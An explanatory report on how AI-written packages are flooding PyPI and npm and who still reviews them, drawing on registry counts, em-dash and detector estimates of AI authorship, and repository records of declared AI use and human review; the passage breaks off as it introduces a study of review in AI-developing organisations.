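# AI-generated packages on PyPI, npm and other public registries, and who still reviews them

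## How public registries work and who checked packages before AI

Package registries are public services that store and distribute reusable software. PyPI, the Python Package Index, serves Python programmers, and npm serves JavaScript programmers. Almost anyone can publish a package on either, and users can install it with a single command. In 2026, new packages began to arrive much faster, many of them apparently written by AI, and programmers started to ask whether anybody still reads the code before it runs on other people's machines.

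A package is a named bundle of code and metadata. Panter and Eisty point out in *MALTA* (2026), a study of abandoned software, that a package often cannot run without other packages, which are called its dependencies. These have dependencies of their own, so a programmer who asks for one package may receive many that she never chose. A modern application has hundreds of dependencies, according to *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint statement by the Open Source Security Foundation and several organisations that run registries.

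Each published version of a package is a release. The README is a text file that explains what the package does and how to use it, and the registry shows it on the package's page. In its *Common questions*, PyPI uses "project" for what most people call a package and "package" for one downloadable file, so its count of projects is the number of packages in the usual sense.

### From upload to installation

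Suppose a programmer wants to publish plaindates, an invented package of a few hundred lines that turns dates typed in any style into one standard form. She first opens an account on PyPI. PyPI's *Terms of Service* (2025) requires a human to open the account, and PyPI also asks for a verified email address and a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. She packs the code with its README and a metadata file that gives the name, version number and dependencies. Then she uploads the bundle from her own computer with a tool called twine.

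PyPI's software checks the form of each upload. It rejects a name that belongs to Python's standard library or looks too much like an existing one, a README that will not display, a file over 100 mebibytes (unless PyPI has raised the limit), and any filename that someone has used before. In 2026 PyPI added stricter tests of file format and a limit of 128 characters on version numbers. No one opens the code during these checks. The package appears as plaindates 0.1.0. Version 0.1.0 is the most common version number on PyPI, according to *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) from piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi computer. The package may well stay at 0.1.0, since 29.3% of packages have only one version.

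Publishing on npm is much the same. The programmer creates an account with a valid email address and runs a publish command, and the package is live within seconds, according to *categorizing package registries* (2025), an overview of how registries differ in design.

When a user types "pip install plaindates", the installer, pip, requests the package from PyPI and downloads the file that best suits the user's machine. As agilearn's *the pypi ecosystem and trust* explains, pip then compares the file's checksum, a fingerprint computed from the contents, with the one PyPI supplied, and installs the file. A matching checksum means that the file arrived unaltered, but the checksum would also match if the file were malware. The npm tool likewise looks up a package's name and version in its registry.

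### What the registries undertake to do

Neither npm nor PyPI promises that a person will read code before it is published. In its terms for open-source users, npm (2022) writes that it "may, but does not promise to, review content". Under those terms, publishers are solely responsible for their packages, users download them at their own risk, and npm caps its liability at $50. PyPI's terms divide responsibility the same way. Both registries can remove packages, and PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspicious package after publication so that nobody can install it until they have looked at it. PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids malware, spam and code that hides its own function, but it does not ban AI-written packages or require publishers to read what they upload.

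PyPI has accepted uploads since 2005, according to its post *Introducing our new Terms of Service* (2025). In the 2010s Mohta, a data scientist at Equifax, asked on a Python mailing list what would happen if someone uploaded malicious code. Mohta was told that anyone could upload to PyPI, and that the people running it would remove a malicious package once they heard of it but could not vouch for individual packages. *Categorizing package registries* lists both PyPI and npm as unreviewed, unlike collections such as Debian's, whose maintainers look at packages first.

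Reading everything would be impossible at current staffing levels. On 25 November 2026 PyPI listed 941,507 projects and 10,195,718 releases. npm is several times larger. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026), a report from a company that sells supply-chain security, counts 5.59 million npm packages and 65.56 million releases at the end of 2025. Sonatype's npm count may be too high, because it also counts 821,300 PyPI packages at the same date, while figures piwheels published the following March imply about 737,000.

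A small group of people runs PyPI. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) describes one full-time safety and security engineer, Mike Fiedler, who works with a handful of volunteer administrators. Together with outside reporters, they dealt with more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. PyPI also has its first support specialist, who has written about an ever-growing backlog of lost accounts and disputed names. OpenSSF put the number of new packages in May 2026 at nearly 900 a day. One person reading for eight hours a day would have about half a minute for each, with no time left for new releases of old packages.

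Staffing at npm is harder to determine because the registry has belonged to GitHub, which is part of Microsoft, since 2020 (GitHub, 2020). At the end of 2014, when npm was an independent company, it had 11 full-time employees and hosted 115,194 packages.

### Where a person could step in

Suppose plaindates has two faults. It reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March even when the user has asked for day-first dates, and it lists a dependency that it never uses. A malicious version also contains a line that copies the user's passwords to a stranger's server.

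Registry review is a check by the registry's own people before they accept a package. A reviewer who opened plaindates would have a fair chance of noticing the password line, and probably the idle dependency. They would probably miss the date error, because the code runs normally and only someone who tried a day-first date would see the problem. Registries that do review packages often check less thoroughly than this. Their reviews range from packaging quality and policy to security, according to *categorizing package registries*, and very few projects read source code systematically.

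Maintainer review happens before a package is released. The reviewer may be the maintainer, who is the person or account that controls the package, or a colleague. Both know what plaindates is for, so this is the best stage to catch the date error, and it takes no work from users. Maintainer review can catch the password line only if someone else added it, for example through a contributed change, because a maintainer who steals passwords will approve her own code.

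That leaves the user check, the judgement of whoever installs the package. A careful user might read the README, see how old the package is and how many others use it, and perhaps open the source, where the password line would be easy to see. She would more likely notice the date error weeks later, in her own records. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations* that attackers can produce READMEs, documentation and code repositories convincing enough to mislead even developers who check them. If plaindates arrives as a dependency of a larger package, she may not know she has it, and she is then relying on the judgement of the maintainer who picked it. Still, a single user's report to PyPI can get the package removed for everyone.

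### AI-written, vibe-coded and reviewed

Code is AI-written if an AI model produced it, whatever a person did with it afterwards. Many packages mix AI-written code with code from people, and for those it is more useful to ask how much came from a model. Code is vibe-coded if an AI wrote it from a person's requests and that person did not review it. Spracklen and colleagues similarly describe vibe coding as building software on a model's suggestions without deeply understanding or reviewing the code. Review is visible if it leaves a public record, such as an approval or a comment by someone other than the author.

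People often confuse AI-written packages with vibe-coded ones, and assume that a package with no visible review had no review at all. Suppose the publisher of plaindates asked an AI assistant to write the whole package, then spent a weekend reading it line by line, tried some day-first dates, and found and corrected the error. Her package is AI-written but not vibe-coded, and it has had better maintainer review than a lot of human-written code. But because she works alone and left no record of that weekend, there is no visible review, and a stranger can't tell her package from one whose publisher read nothing.

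If a programmer had written plaindates by hand, without AI, it could not be called vibe-coded. But if nobody except the programmer had looked at it, the date error would have reached the public. Anyone who trusted human code and distrusted AI code would misjudge both packages. Spracklen and colleagues sensibly advise companies to teach their staff that "AI-generated" does not mean "reviewed", and the same applies to "human-written".

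A public approval is decent evidence that somebody looked at a change, but not proof, because a colleague can approve it with one click without reading it. A missing record is even weaker evidence that nobody looked, since someone who reads the code alone in their spare time leaves none.

### The claim that human gatekeeping has been lost

In *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, André Staltz (2026) writes that open source "used to be consumed consciously", with popularity or human review as a guide, and adds, "This is no longer true." He concludes that automated package scanning is the only viable defence, and he has a commercial interest in saying so because he works for Socket, which sells it. His account is the clearest statement of what has been lost, but it depends on several premises that need separate support.

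Staltz holds that developers used to choose their packages deliberately, and that maintainers picked the dependencies of those packages by hand. He presents this historical claim as common knowledge, without measuring how carefully anyone chose.

He does offer evidence that AI tools have since taken over choosing packages. Google searches for date pickers, the small calendars on web forms, fell by about 80% between 2024 and 2026, while downloads of the package react-datepicker kept rising. Assistants may be installing the package without being asked, but the figures are equally consistent with developers asking a chatbot instead of Google to compare the options and still deciding for themselves.

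The claim also requires that AI writes many of the new packages and that their publishers do not read them. Counts and text markers can help establish that AI wrote the packages. Separate evidence is needed that publishers did not read them, since a publisher may read an AI-written package, as the weekend reader did.

Finally, the loss of gatekeepers affects safety or quality only if nothing else does their work. Staltz's view partly weakens the case for alarm, because he thinks the packages AI selects are "by and large better than what humans would choose". He worries instead that nobody can see how AI selects them.

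PyPI and npm never had people read packages before publication, so AI cannot have ended that kind of review. Maintainers and users have always decided for themselves whether to check a package. The midnight version of plaindates could have been published as easily in 2015 as today, with nobody at the registry to stop it.

Before AI, the effort of writing a package kept some low-value packages off the registries. Suppose a package called plaindates, with working code and a decent README, takes thirty hours to write by hand and one hour with an AI assistant. Its author will spend thirty hours only if she expects a good deal of use, reputation or enjoyment from it, but almost any reason will justify one hour, so many more packages of slight value become worth publishing. Writing the package by hand also made her work through the code, so at least one person had understood it. A full README was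 a fair sign to strangers that its author had put in the time. Spracklen and colleagues make a related point about programming in general, that what once required a foundation built up over much time and effort is now a copy-and-paste operation.

The effort of making a package did not keep out spam, because scripts could always produce packages with nothing useful inside, with almost no work. At least 562,743 of the 1,390,303 packages created on npm in twelve months, or 40%, were spam, according to an analysis from around 2023 carried by JavaScript Weekly. An older npm post, *Numerically Precise Metrics*, describes a purge of spam packages so large that npm changed how it counted packages, and the total on its front page dropped by about 2%. PyPI reports that spammers come back "with some regularity" and that its administrators sometimes suspend new registrations when the volume overwhelms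 them.

The effort of writing code that runs and a README that makes sense held back some packages of that kind. It was a coarse filter that let through hasty uploads and any attacker willing to put in the hours. The case for it rests on reasoning about how much work a package took, and nobody at PyPI or npm ever had the job of maintaining it. An AI assistant can now produce both the code and the README in an hour, so if effort did filter anything, its loss should show among packages that have both.

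## Registry counts and signs of AI writing in READMEs

If AI assistants have made packages much easier to produce, more of them should be reaching the registries. PyPI and npm record when each package first appeared, so anyone can count the new ones. It is harder to work out what they are and who or what wrote them.

### PyPI up to early 2026

In *So where are all the AI apps?*, published on 12 March 2026, Gallagher and Dimmendaal of the AI research company Answer.AI looked for an effect of AI on PyPI and found very little. They started from a common sceptical argument that if AI makes programmers two, ten or a hundred times as productive, as enthusiasts report, there should be a lot of extra software somewhere. They chose PyPI because it is large, public and consistently measured.

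Gallagher and Dimmendaal first plotted the number of new packages per month. It was mostly between 5,000 and 15,000, with no visible change after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months were much higher, which they attributed to spam and malware.

A new package may be a trivial demonstration that nobody uses, so they also examined the 15,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI in December 2025, grouped by the year each first appeared. For each group, they calculated the median number of releases per package in its first twelve months, its second twelve months and so on, excluding test versions.

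Packages from 2014 had a median of six releases in their first year. The median had already reached ten for packages from 2019, before modern coding assistants existed, and was 13 for packages that appeared after ChatGPT. Gallagher and Dimmendaal think the spread of automated build services such as GitHub Actions explains the increase as well as AI does. These services can publish releases automatically, which is presumably how one package, spanishconjugator, came to have the 9,475 versions that piwheels found. Maintainers still released less often as their packages aged, as they had before ChatGPT.

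The result was different for packages about AI. Gallagher and Dimmendaal had GPT-5.2 sort the packages by their descriptions, and its labels matched theirs on 93 of the 100 packages they labelled themselves. AI packages first released in 2023 had a median of 20 releases in their first year, almost twice the median for other packages from that year. In the more popular half of the sample, recent AI packages had 21 to 26 releases, compared with about ten for the others.

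A package about AI, such as a tool that connects a chatbot to a database, may be written entirely by hand. Gallagher and Dimmendaal considered whether people who build AI tools are better at using them, but that should have sped up all AI packages, and the jump was mostly in the popular ones. Investors paying many people to work on AI software may also explain the jump. In their sample, 185 of the 1,396 packages from 2021 were about AI, compared with 423 of the 1,150 from 2024. Their data could not show how much each explanation contributed.

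They concluded that AI had not produced a general boom in Python software, and that its main measurable effect was a burst of updates to packages about AI. Their sample covered only the most downloaded packages, about 2% of PyPI, so it was good for studying software that people use but poor for finding a flood of low-value packages. Only the monthly count could have revealed such a flood, and it showed none up to early 2026.

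### The surge in 2026

Gallagher and Dimmendaal noted in an April update to their article that PyPI had gained over 25,000 new packages in March 2026, nearly double the number in March 2025. In its review of the previous year, PyPI (2025) reported a little over 130,000 new projects, or about 10,800 a month.

The new rate lasted. OpenSSF's daily figure for May comes to about 28,000 new packages for the month. PyPI's total grew by roughly 25,000 packages a month between the piwheels count in March and 25 November. The true rate was probably a little lower, because piwheels leaves out packages with no released version. Releases have grown more slowly than new packages. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026) puts the weekly number of releases in May at 30% above 2025.

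The statement that package creation had not visibly increased was right for Gallagher and Dimmendaal's data but is now out of date. Their findings about release frequency still hold, because they cover the most downloaded packages of December 2025, none of which could have been created in March 2026. It is too early to assume that people use the new packages much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate increase in new apps across four major marketplaces but no increase in total usage, so the new apps may not be used much.

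Growth on npm was steeper. Staltz, whose employer, Socket, sells package scanning, counted the packages published there between June 2025 and mid-May 2026. About 40,000 new packages appeared each month until January, and then the monthly number climbed steadily to about 100,000. A year earlier, Staltz had suspected that npm was past its peak.

Staltz also plotted only the packages with at least 100 downloads a week, to leave out fake and dead ones. He calls these "real and reusable packages". The number created per month rose from about 3,000 in mid-2025 to over 10,000 in 2026. He does not mention this filter for the larger count, which cannot have used it because it includes ten times as many packages.

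The filter of 100 downloads a week is weaker than it sounds because some downloads of any package come from machines. Socket itself copies every new package within minutes, and Staltz concedes that some packages may be gaming the numbers. His description also suggests that he used current downloads for packages of every age. If so, a package from 2019 still needed 100 downloads a week seven years later, while one from April 2026 needed them only in its first weeks. This difference may explain part of the steep rise at the end of his chart.

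Even so, the filtered count is some evidence that the new packages aren't all rubbish. About 3,000 of 40,000 monthly packages (7.5%) passed the filter in mid-2025, and about 10,000 of 100,000 (10%) passed it in 2026. If nobody installed the additional packages, the share would have fallen sharply.

### Spam floods and other distortions

A single spam campaign can greatly inflate a count of new packages. The IndonesianFoods campaign put over 150,000 packages on npm, according to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. That is nearly four months of npm's output at the 2025 rate. Far fewer packages can distort the counts for smaller registries. In May 2026, over 2,000 junk packages reached RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, according to The News International's *OpenAI agents flood RubyGems with 2,000 junk packages* (2026). PyPI has tried to prevent spam by refusing new accounts from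 certain email domains.

Spam also makes it hard to compare counts from different years. The analysis from around 2023 that JavaScript Weekly carried works out to about 116,000 new npm packages a month, up to 69,000 of them not spam. npm's raw count had therefore passed 100,000 new packages a month well before the 2026 surge, and even without the identified spam it was higher than Staltz's 40,000. The two counts may treat packages that npm later removed differently. Staltz's statement that npm had seen no such sudden growth in 15 years applies only to the packages that passed his download filter.

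Gallagher and Dimmendaal had dismissed earlier spikes on PyPI as spam, but they don't say in their April note whether they checked March 2026 for it. The best check is in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), in which Malo, Yu and Qiu studied new packages on four registries. For PyPI, they made a second count of only the packages that had another release within 90 days. This helps filter out spam, because spammers who upload thousands of empty packages rarely update them.

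Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the monthly counts and allowed its slope to change in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and in February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI tool that can edit files, run tests and revise its own work over many steps. New packages on PyPI had grown by an average of 26% a year before ChatGPT. Growth then fell to 1% a year and recovered to 23% after February 2025. Leaving out one-off packages made hardly any difference to the February 2025 change, when the slope rose by 19.5 log points a year in the full count and 17.9 in the count that required a second release (for small changes, a log point is close to 1%).

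That is good evidence that spam did not produce most of the growth, but the check is imperfect because an agent can publish a second release minutes after the first, and many legitimate packages never have one. Malo and colleagues name spam as a possible influence, along with changes in registry policy and in the number of developers.

The timing of the growth is weaker evidence that coding agents caused it. In tests that placed the second change of slope in each month from August 2024 to August 2025, the PyPI data fitted best with August 2024, before Claude Code existed. That was also the earliest month tested, so an even earlier one might fit better. The jump in March 2026 matches the spread of agents more closely. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that their adoption on GitHub picked up sharply at the start of that year.

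Activity outside the registries increased too. Malo and colleagues report that programmers uploaded changes to public code on GitHub 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, compared with an earlier average increase of 15% a year. These uploads increased in 99% of the 184 economies with data. A few spammers on PyPI or npm could not have caused such a widespread increase, so it seems people and their tools were producing much more code.

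Some growth in package counts has nothing to do with AI or spam. By March 2026 PyPI had over 20,000 packages with names beginning with "odoo", by piwheels' count. Most are probably add-ons for Odoo, a suite of business software, and the prefix had not been among the most common in 2021. A project that publishes each add-on as a separate package can add thousands to the total without anyone programming faster. PyPI also had 13,420 packages whose names contained "mcp", short for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. The name indicates what a package is for, but doesn't show whether its author used AI to write it.

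### What em dashes in READMEs can show

Staltz estimated how many of the new npm packages AI had written by looking for em dashes in their READMEs, because current AI tools use them unusually often. Until January 2026, about 5% of new packages had an em dash in their README, and by May the share was over 30%. Staltz treats the 5% as the normal human level and concludes that AI is "more than doubling the number of packages per month".

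Em dashes have become more common on the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, analysed 490,000 English-language pages. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found 4.6 em dashes per 10,000 words in the second half of 2024 and 11.2 in the first half of 2026. They warn that a dash alone does not show that AI wrote a text, because people use dashes too.

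Staltz's figures work out to about 2,000 new packages a month with an em dash in the README and 38,000 without one in late 2025. By May, about 30,000 had one and 70,000 did not. Of the 60,000 additional packages a month, 28,000 had an em dash and 32,000 did not. If AI was behind the whole increase, more than half of the READMEs it added must have had no em dash.

A short formula shows how far the dashes can narrow down the AI-written share. Call that share a. Let b be the proportion of human-written READMEs with a dash, and p the proportion of AI-written ones with a dash. The share of all READMEs with a dash, s, is then

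s = b(1 − a) + pa

Suppose that 40 of 100 READMEs are AI-written, that 70% of those have a dash, and that 5% of the human ones do. The AI-written READMEs contribute 28 dashed ones and the human READMEs contribute three, which makes 31 in all. Solving the formula for a gives

a = (s − b) / (p − b)

With Staltz's figures, b is 5% and s is 30%. He did not measure p, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table applies each estimate to 100,000 new packages a month.

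| AI-written READMEs that have a dash (p) | AI-written share (a) | Packages with AI-written READMEs | Packages with human-written READMEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 26,000 | 74,000 |
| 70% | 38% | 38,000 | 62,000 |
| 50% | 56% | 56,000 | 44,000 |
| 30% | 100% | 100,000 | 0 |

Many AI-written READMEs probably have no dash, which would put the AI-written share well above 26%. If they all had one, people would be writing the READMEs of 74,000 packages a month, up from 40,000 at most before the surge. Human output is unlikely to have risen by about 85% in some four months, just when AI made writing by hand less necessary.

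If people kept publishing 40,000 packages a month and AI accounted for the other 60,000, 47% of AI-written READMEs would have a dash, which is a believable rate. But this calculation cannot support Staltz's conclusion, because it assumes that AI caused the whole increase.

The 74,000 could also be nearly right. The formula allows for only two kinds of README, so it counts a spam package with an empty or copied README as human-written. Some programmers may also have used AI to finish the code sooner and then written the README themselves. In that case too, AI would have increased the number of packages without adding dashes to their READMEs.

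The human rate, b, is uncertain but affects the estimate less. People were already using AI tools in 2025, so some of the 5% probably came from AI-written READMEs. If the true rate was 2%, the AI-written share at p = 70% would be 41% instead of 38%.

README length may matter more, since Staltz counted any README with at least one dash, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. In 2023 and 2024, the web pages in the Pew study had about five em dashes per 10,000 words. If dashes fell at random at that rate, lengthening READMEs from 100 to 700 words would raise the share containing one from about 5% to about 30%. The real effect would be smaller because some writers use many dashes and others use none. But if READMEs across npm suddenly became that much longer, AI would be the most likely explanation.

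The writing style of AI models also changes over time. Bestvater and colleagues tracked words that AI models tend to use, such as "delve" and "pivotal". These words roughly doubled in frequency during 2023 and then levelled off, while em dashes became more common only from 2025. A jump in em dashes may therefore mean that more people are using AI, or that the same people have switched to a model that uses more dashes. A publisher can also tell the assistant to leave them out.

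Given these caveats, dashes can give a minimum for the share of READMEs written by AI, but no useful maximum. If people writing without AI still used dashes in about 5% of READMEs, AI wrote at least 26% of new READMEs by May 2026, or about 26,000 a month.

### How trained text detectors work and fail

Checking for em dashes is a crude way to detect AI text. It wrongly flags 5% of human-written READMEs and catches an unknown proportion of AI-written ones. A trained detector combines many features of a text, including patterns in word choice and sentence structure too subtle for a reader to notice.

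Pangram, a company that sells such a detector, trained it on human texts that AI systems had edited to varying degrees, according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. A model can learn from such examples to estimate how much of a text comes from AI. Open Pangram, the version that Bestvater and colleagues used, gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The user chooses the threshold for flagging a text. Pew counted a page as showing meaningful signs of AI writing or editing if it scored 0.2 or more. A lower threshold misses less AI-written text (fewer false negatives) but wrongly flags more human text (more false positives).

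By this method, 10% of the pages in Pew's sample from July 2026 showed signs of AI writing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The detector also flagged about 1% of the pages collected in 2021 and 2022, when hardly any AI-written text was online. Pew Research Center attributes this mainly to false positives.

To check the results, Pew also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial model. The two models agreed on 96% of them, but most pages are human-written, and two detectors that nearly always label pages "human" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pew therefore trusts the detector for trends across many pages but cautions against treating its result for any one page as definitive.

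Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* cites a 2023 paper that tested 14 detectors and called the available tools "neither accurate nor reliable". Indicator adds that commercial tools have since done far better in tests, though people still argue about how to use them.

Most of that improvement concerns ordinary prose, which a README usually isn't. The README for plaindates, the invented date package, might contain a heading, an installation command, a bullet list of the date styles it reads, two lines of example code and a licence name. Pangram's *Model card* for version 3.3 of its detector warns of more false positives in bullet lists, instructions, technical manuals and templated writing. It recommends removing headers and human-written instructions before a check, which would leave almost nothing of this README. Pangram's *All About False Positives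 in AI Detectors* advises against screening short bullet lists, template-based writing and instruction manuals at all.

False negatives are a particular problem when models change quickly. In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that its detector had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released version 3.3 to correct this (Pangram, 2026). Version 4 followed in July, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4*. Anyone who used the older detector on npm READMEs that spring, when many new packages were being published, might have missed some written by the newest models.

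No published study appears to have run a trained text detector over the READMEs of PyPI or npm. The nearest work deals with code and its documentation. *Code2Doc* (2025), which describes a collection of documented code for training AI models, used rules instead of a trained detector to look for stock phrases, template-like language and a suspiciously complete set of standard sections. The rules flagged 387 pieces of documentation, or 2.9%. This figure cannot be generalized to new packages, because the filter was deliberately cautious and the collection had already been filtered by date. Standard sections would also be a poor sign of AI writing in a README, since careful human authors include them too.

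*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) applied detectors to code and comments written between 2021 and 2025. The share of code flagged as likely AI-written fell in most repositories, while the share of comments flagged barely changed. AI coding tools spread rapidly over those years, so the detectors were probably responding to something other than AI authorship. The study treats their output only as a proxy.

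A study of READMEs could avoid the worst of these problems by calibrating the detector first. READMEs published before November 2022 would show how often it wrongly flags human writing, and READMEs generated with current tools would show how often it catches AI writing. These two rates would replace b and p in the formula. If a detector flagged 2% of the human READMEs, 95% of the AI-written ones and 30% of all new ones, the AI-written share would be 30%. With the em dash as the marker, the share could be anywhere between 26% and 100%.

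### From an AI-written README to unreviewed code

Even a perfect detector would only establish who wrote the README. Suppose the publisher of plaindates writes all the code by hand but has an AI assistant write the README because she dislikes writing documentation, or polish her draft because English is her third language. Her README will be full of em dashes although no AI has touched the code. Other people have an assistant write a whole package and then write a three-line README themselves.

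In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to over 30 million GitHub changes by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. This supports the idea that a lot of new code comes from AI, but they did not examine which PyPI packages contain it. Explicit AI labels are much rarer. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found them on only 3.72% of recent changes to important npm packages and 2.57% of those to important PyPI packages.

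A person may still have reviewed what an AI wrote, as the publisher who spent a weekend reading plaindates did. The post of PyPI statistics from piwheels is a real example, though of prose, not code. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped write it, and a person reviewed and edited the text before publication.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 new npm packages in a month have AI-written READMEs and that 40,000 of these also have AI-written code. If publishers read the code before release for half of those 40,000, then 20,000 are vibe-coded. If they read it for nine in ten, only 4,000 are, though the READMEs could be identical in both cases.

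## Repository records of AI authorship and human review

A code repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them, so it can sometimes show whether anyone read the code, which a README cannot. Many open-source projects keep their repositories public on GitHub, where researchers can look for signs of AI use and human review.

### What a repository records

Suppose the publisher of plaindates, the invented date package, keeps her code on GitHub. Whenever she saves a set of changes, a program called git creates a commit, which records the changes, their author, the date and a short message. If an AI assistant helped, the message may end with a co-author line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Strangers can learn from this line that an AI took part, but not whether she read what it wrote. Git itself keeps no data on reviews, as *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz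 and Williams, 2022) points out.

GitHub does keep such data. A user who wants to fix the date error in plaindates opens a pull request, a proposal to add his commits to the project. The publisher can comment on individual lines, approve the proposal and merge it, which makes his commits part of the main code. A comment on a specific line is the best evidence that she read the change, because she could hardly question how the code treats day-first dates without reading it. An approval is weaker evidence because it takes only one click. If she merges the request without comment, the record shows only that a second person accepted the change.

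Researchers often count several kinds of repository record as review. Imtiaz and Williams wrote a program that counts a commit as reviewed if someone used GitHub's review feature on it, if an account other than the author's merged or committed it, or if one of two outside review tools left a record on it. For about 40% of the 110,657 commits the program counted as reviewed, the evidence was that a different account had merged or committed them.

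Counting comments can overstate how much human review a pull request received. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) sorted the comments people left on AI-written pull requests. They found that 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, and another 7% were commands to other automated services. The remaining comments, which they labelled human review, include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

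The registry also holds its own copy of the code, which may differ from the repository's. In December 2021, Imtiaz and Williams collected recent updates of the most downloaded packages and found that 34% of those on PyPI and 35% of those on npm contained at least one file missing from the repository. Many of these files were probably compiled or machine-generated code. But the publisher of plaindates uploads from her own computer, so she could include a file that no reviewer on GitHub has seen.

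### Declared AI use behind popular packages

A declared AI signal is an explicit marker in a commit's record that an AI tool wrote the change or helped with it. The widest count of them is Nesbitt's *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, from August 2026. Nesbitt took the packages that others depend on most across 16 registries, traced them to 5,682 GitHub repositories and searched a year of commits for four signals:

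- a known AI agent as the author or committer
- a co-author line naming an AI tool
- an "Assisted-By" line naming an AI tool or model
- an attribution in a format peculiar to one tool

The share of commits with at least one of these signals rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Most of the increase came in February and March, after which the monthly rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3%. Over the same year, the share of active repositories with a signal rose from 2.4% to 15.4%.

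Claude Code accounted for almost all of the jump in early 2026. Its co-author lines rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while Cursor's rose from 1 to 48 and GitHub Copilot's from 1 to 2. Claude Code adds its line by default, according to *Agentic Much?*, so its growing popularity is easy to see in the record. Anthropic also released two new models that February. Nearly all the growth was in commits that credit an AI as a helper, while the share of commits that agents made under their own names barely changed over the year, from 0.40% to 0.41%.

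The full-year averages were 2.57% for PyPI and 3.72% for npm, but use was uneven across repositories. Of the 3,533 repositories with any commits that year, 2,846 had no declared AI use, and ten supplied 41% of the marked commits. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, had a rate of 6.84%, but the rate fell to 0.88% when Nesbitt removed the repositories run by Microsoft and its product teams. Nesbitt did not repeat that test for PyPI or npm, so a few companies may also account for much of their rates.

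*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, published by the analyst firm RedMonk in July 2026, reports a far lower figure, with AI markers on less than 1% of about 24,000 commits to 15 projects in the first half of the year. RedMonk looked only for AI authors and co-authors. Nesbitt therefore ran both this narrow search and the wider one on both sets of projects, covering the same six months and excluding merge commits, which only join two lines of work.

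| Signals counted | The 15 projects | The 5,682 repositories |
|---|---|---|
| AI author or AI co-author only | 0.54% | 3.57% |
| All four signals | 1.05% | 4.13% |

Adding the two extra signals raises either rate by about half a percentage point, while switching to the larger set of projects raises it by about three points. So the choice of sample accounts for roughly 85% of the gap between 0.54% and 4.13%.

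RedMonk chose five small, five medium and five large projects by number of contributors, and favoured those written in C, an old language common in basic infrastructure. Nesbitt's set includes many smaller, newer and company-run repositories. RedMonk concluded that AI-generated "slop" had not yet overrun open-source code. That conclusion is fair for its 15 established projects, almost half of which had no marked commits, but other projects may be very different.

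### Why declared signals are a minimum

AI tools do not have to record their involvement, and users can remove the records these tools leave. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor lets them turn it off. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, the default setting for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. A rise in declared AI authorship can therefore come from a new default as well as from more use of AI.

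Nesbitt's scan suggests that some AI use goes undeclared. It found 353 repositories with instruction files that tell coding agents how to build, test and change the project. In 125 of them, no commit that year declared any AI help. Some of those developers may have written instructions and never used them, but that is unlikely to be true of them all.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise AI commits without the signatures that coding agents leave. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, deleted the signatures of five agents and trained detectors on what was left. Given a random AI commit and a random human commit, the best detector gave the AI commit the higher score 86% of the time. It relied mainly on the size of the change and the length of the message. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with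 ten for human messages.

Only about 6% of the commits carried AI signatures, which limits how useful detection is. At that rate, 1,000 commits would include about 60 from an AI and 940 from people. A detector that catches half of the AI commits and wrongly flags 6% of the human ones would flag 30 AI commits and about 56 human ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. In the actual test, at most 33% of flagged commits had originally carried an AI signature. The true share from AI may be higher, since some unsigned commits were probably AI work too.

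Horikawa and colleagues also describe a dispute that cannot be settled from the repository record. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and the contributor replied that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The pull request had no AI signature, so a study based on signatures would classify its commits as human.

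Repository records can also overstate AI's role, since a co-author line can credit an AI that did very little. Developers may hide or exaggerate their use of AI, depending on what a community rewards, according to *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026). However, counting commits understates how much code comes from AI, because AI commits tend to be larger. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for the median human commit.

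### How often people review AI-marked changes

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured both AI use and human review in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

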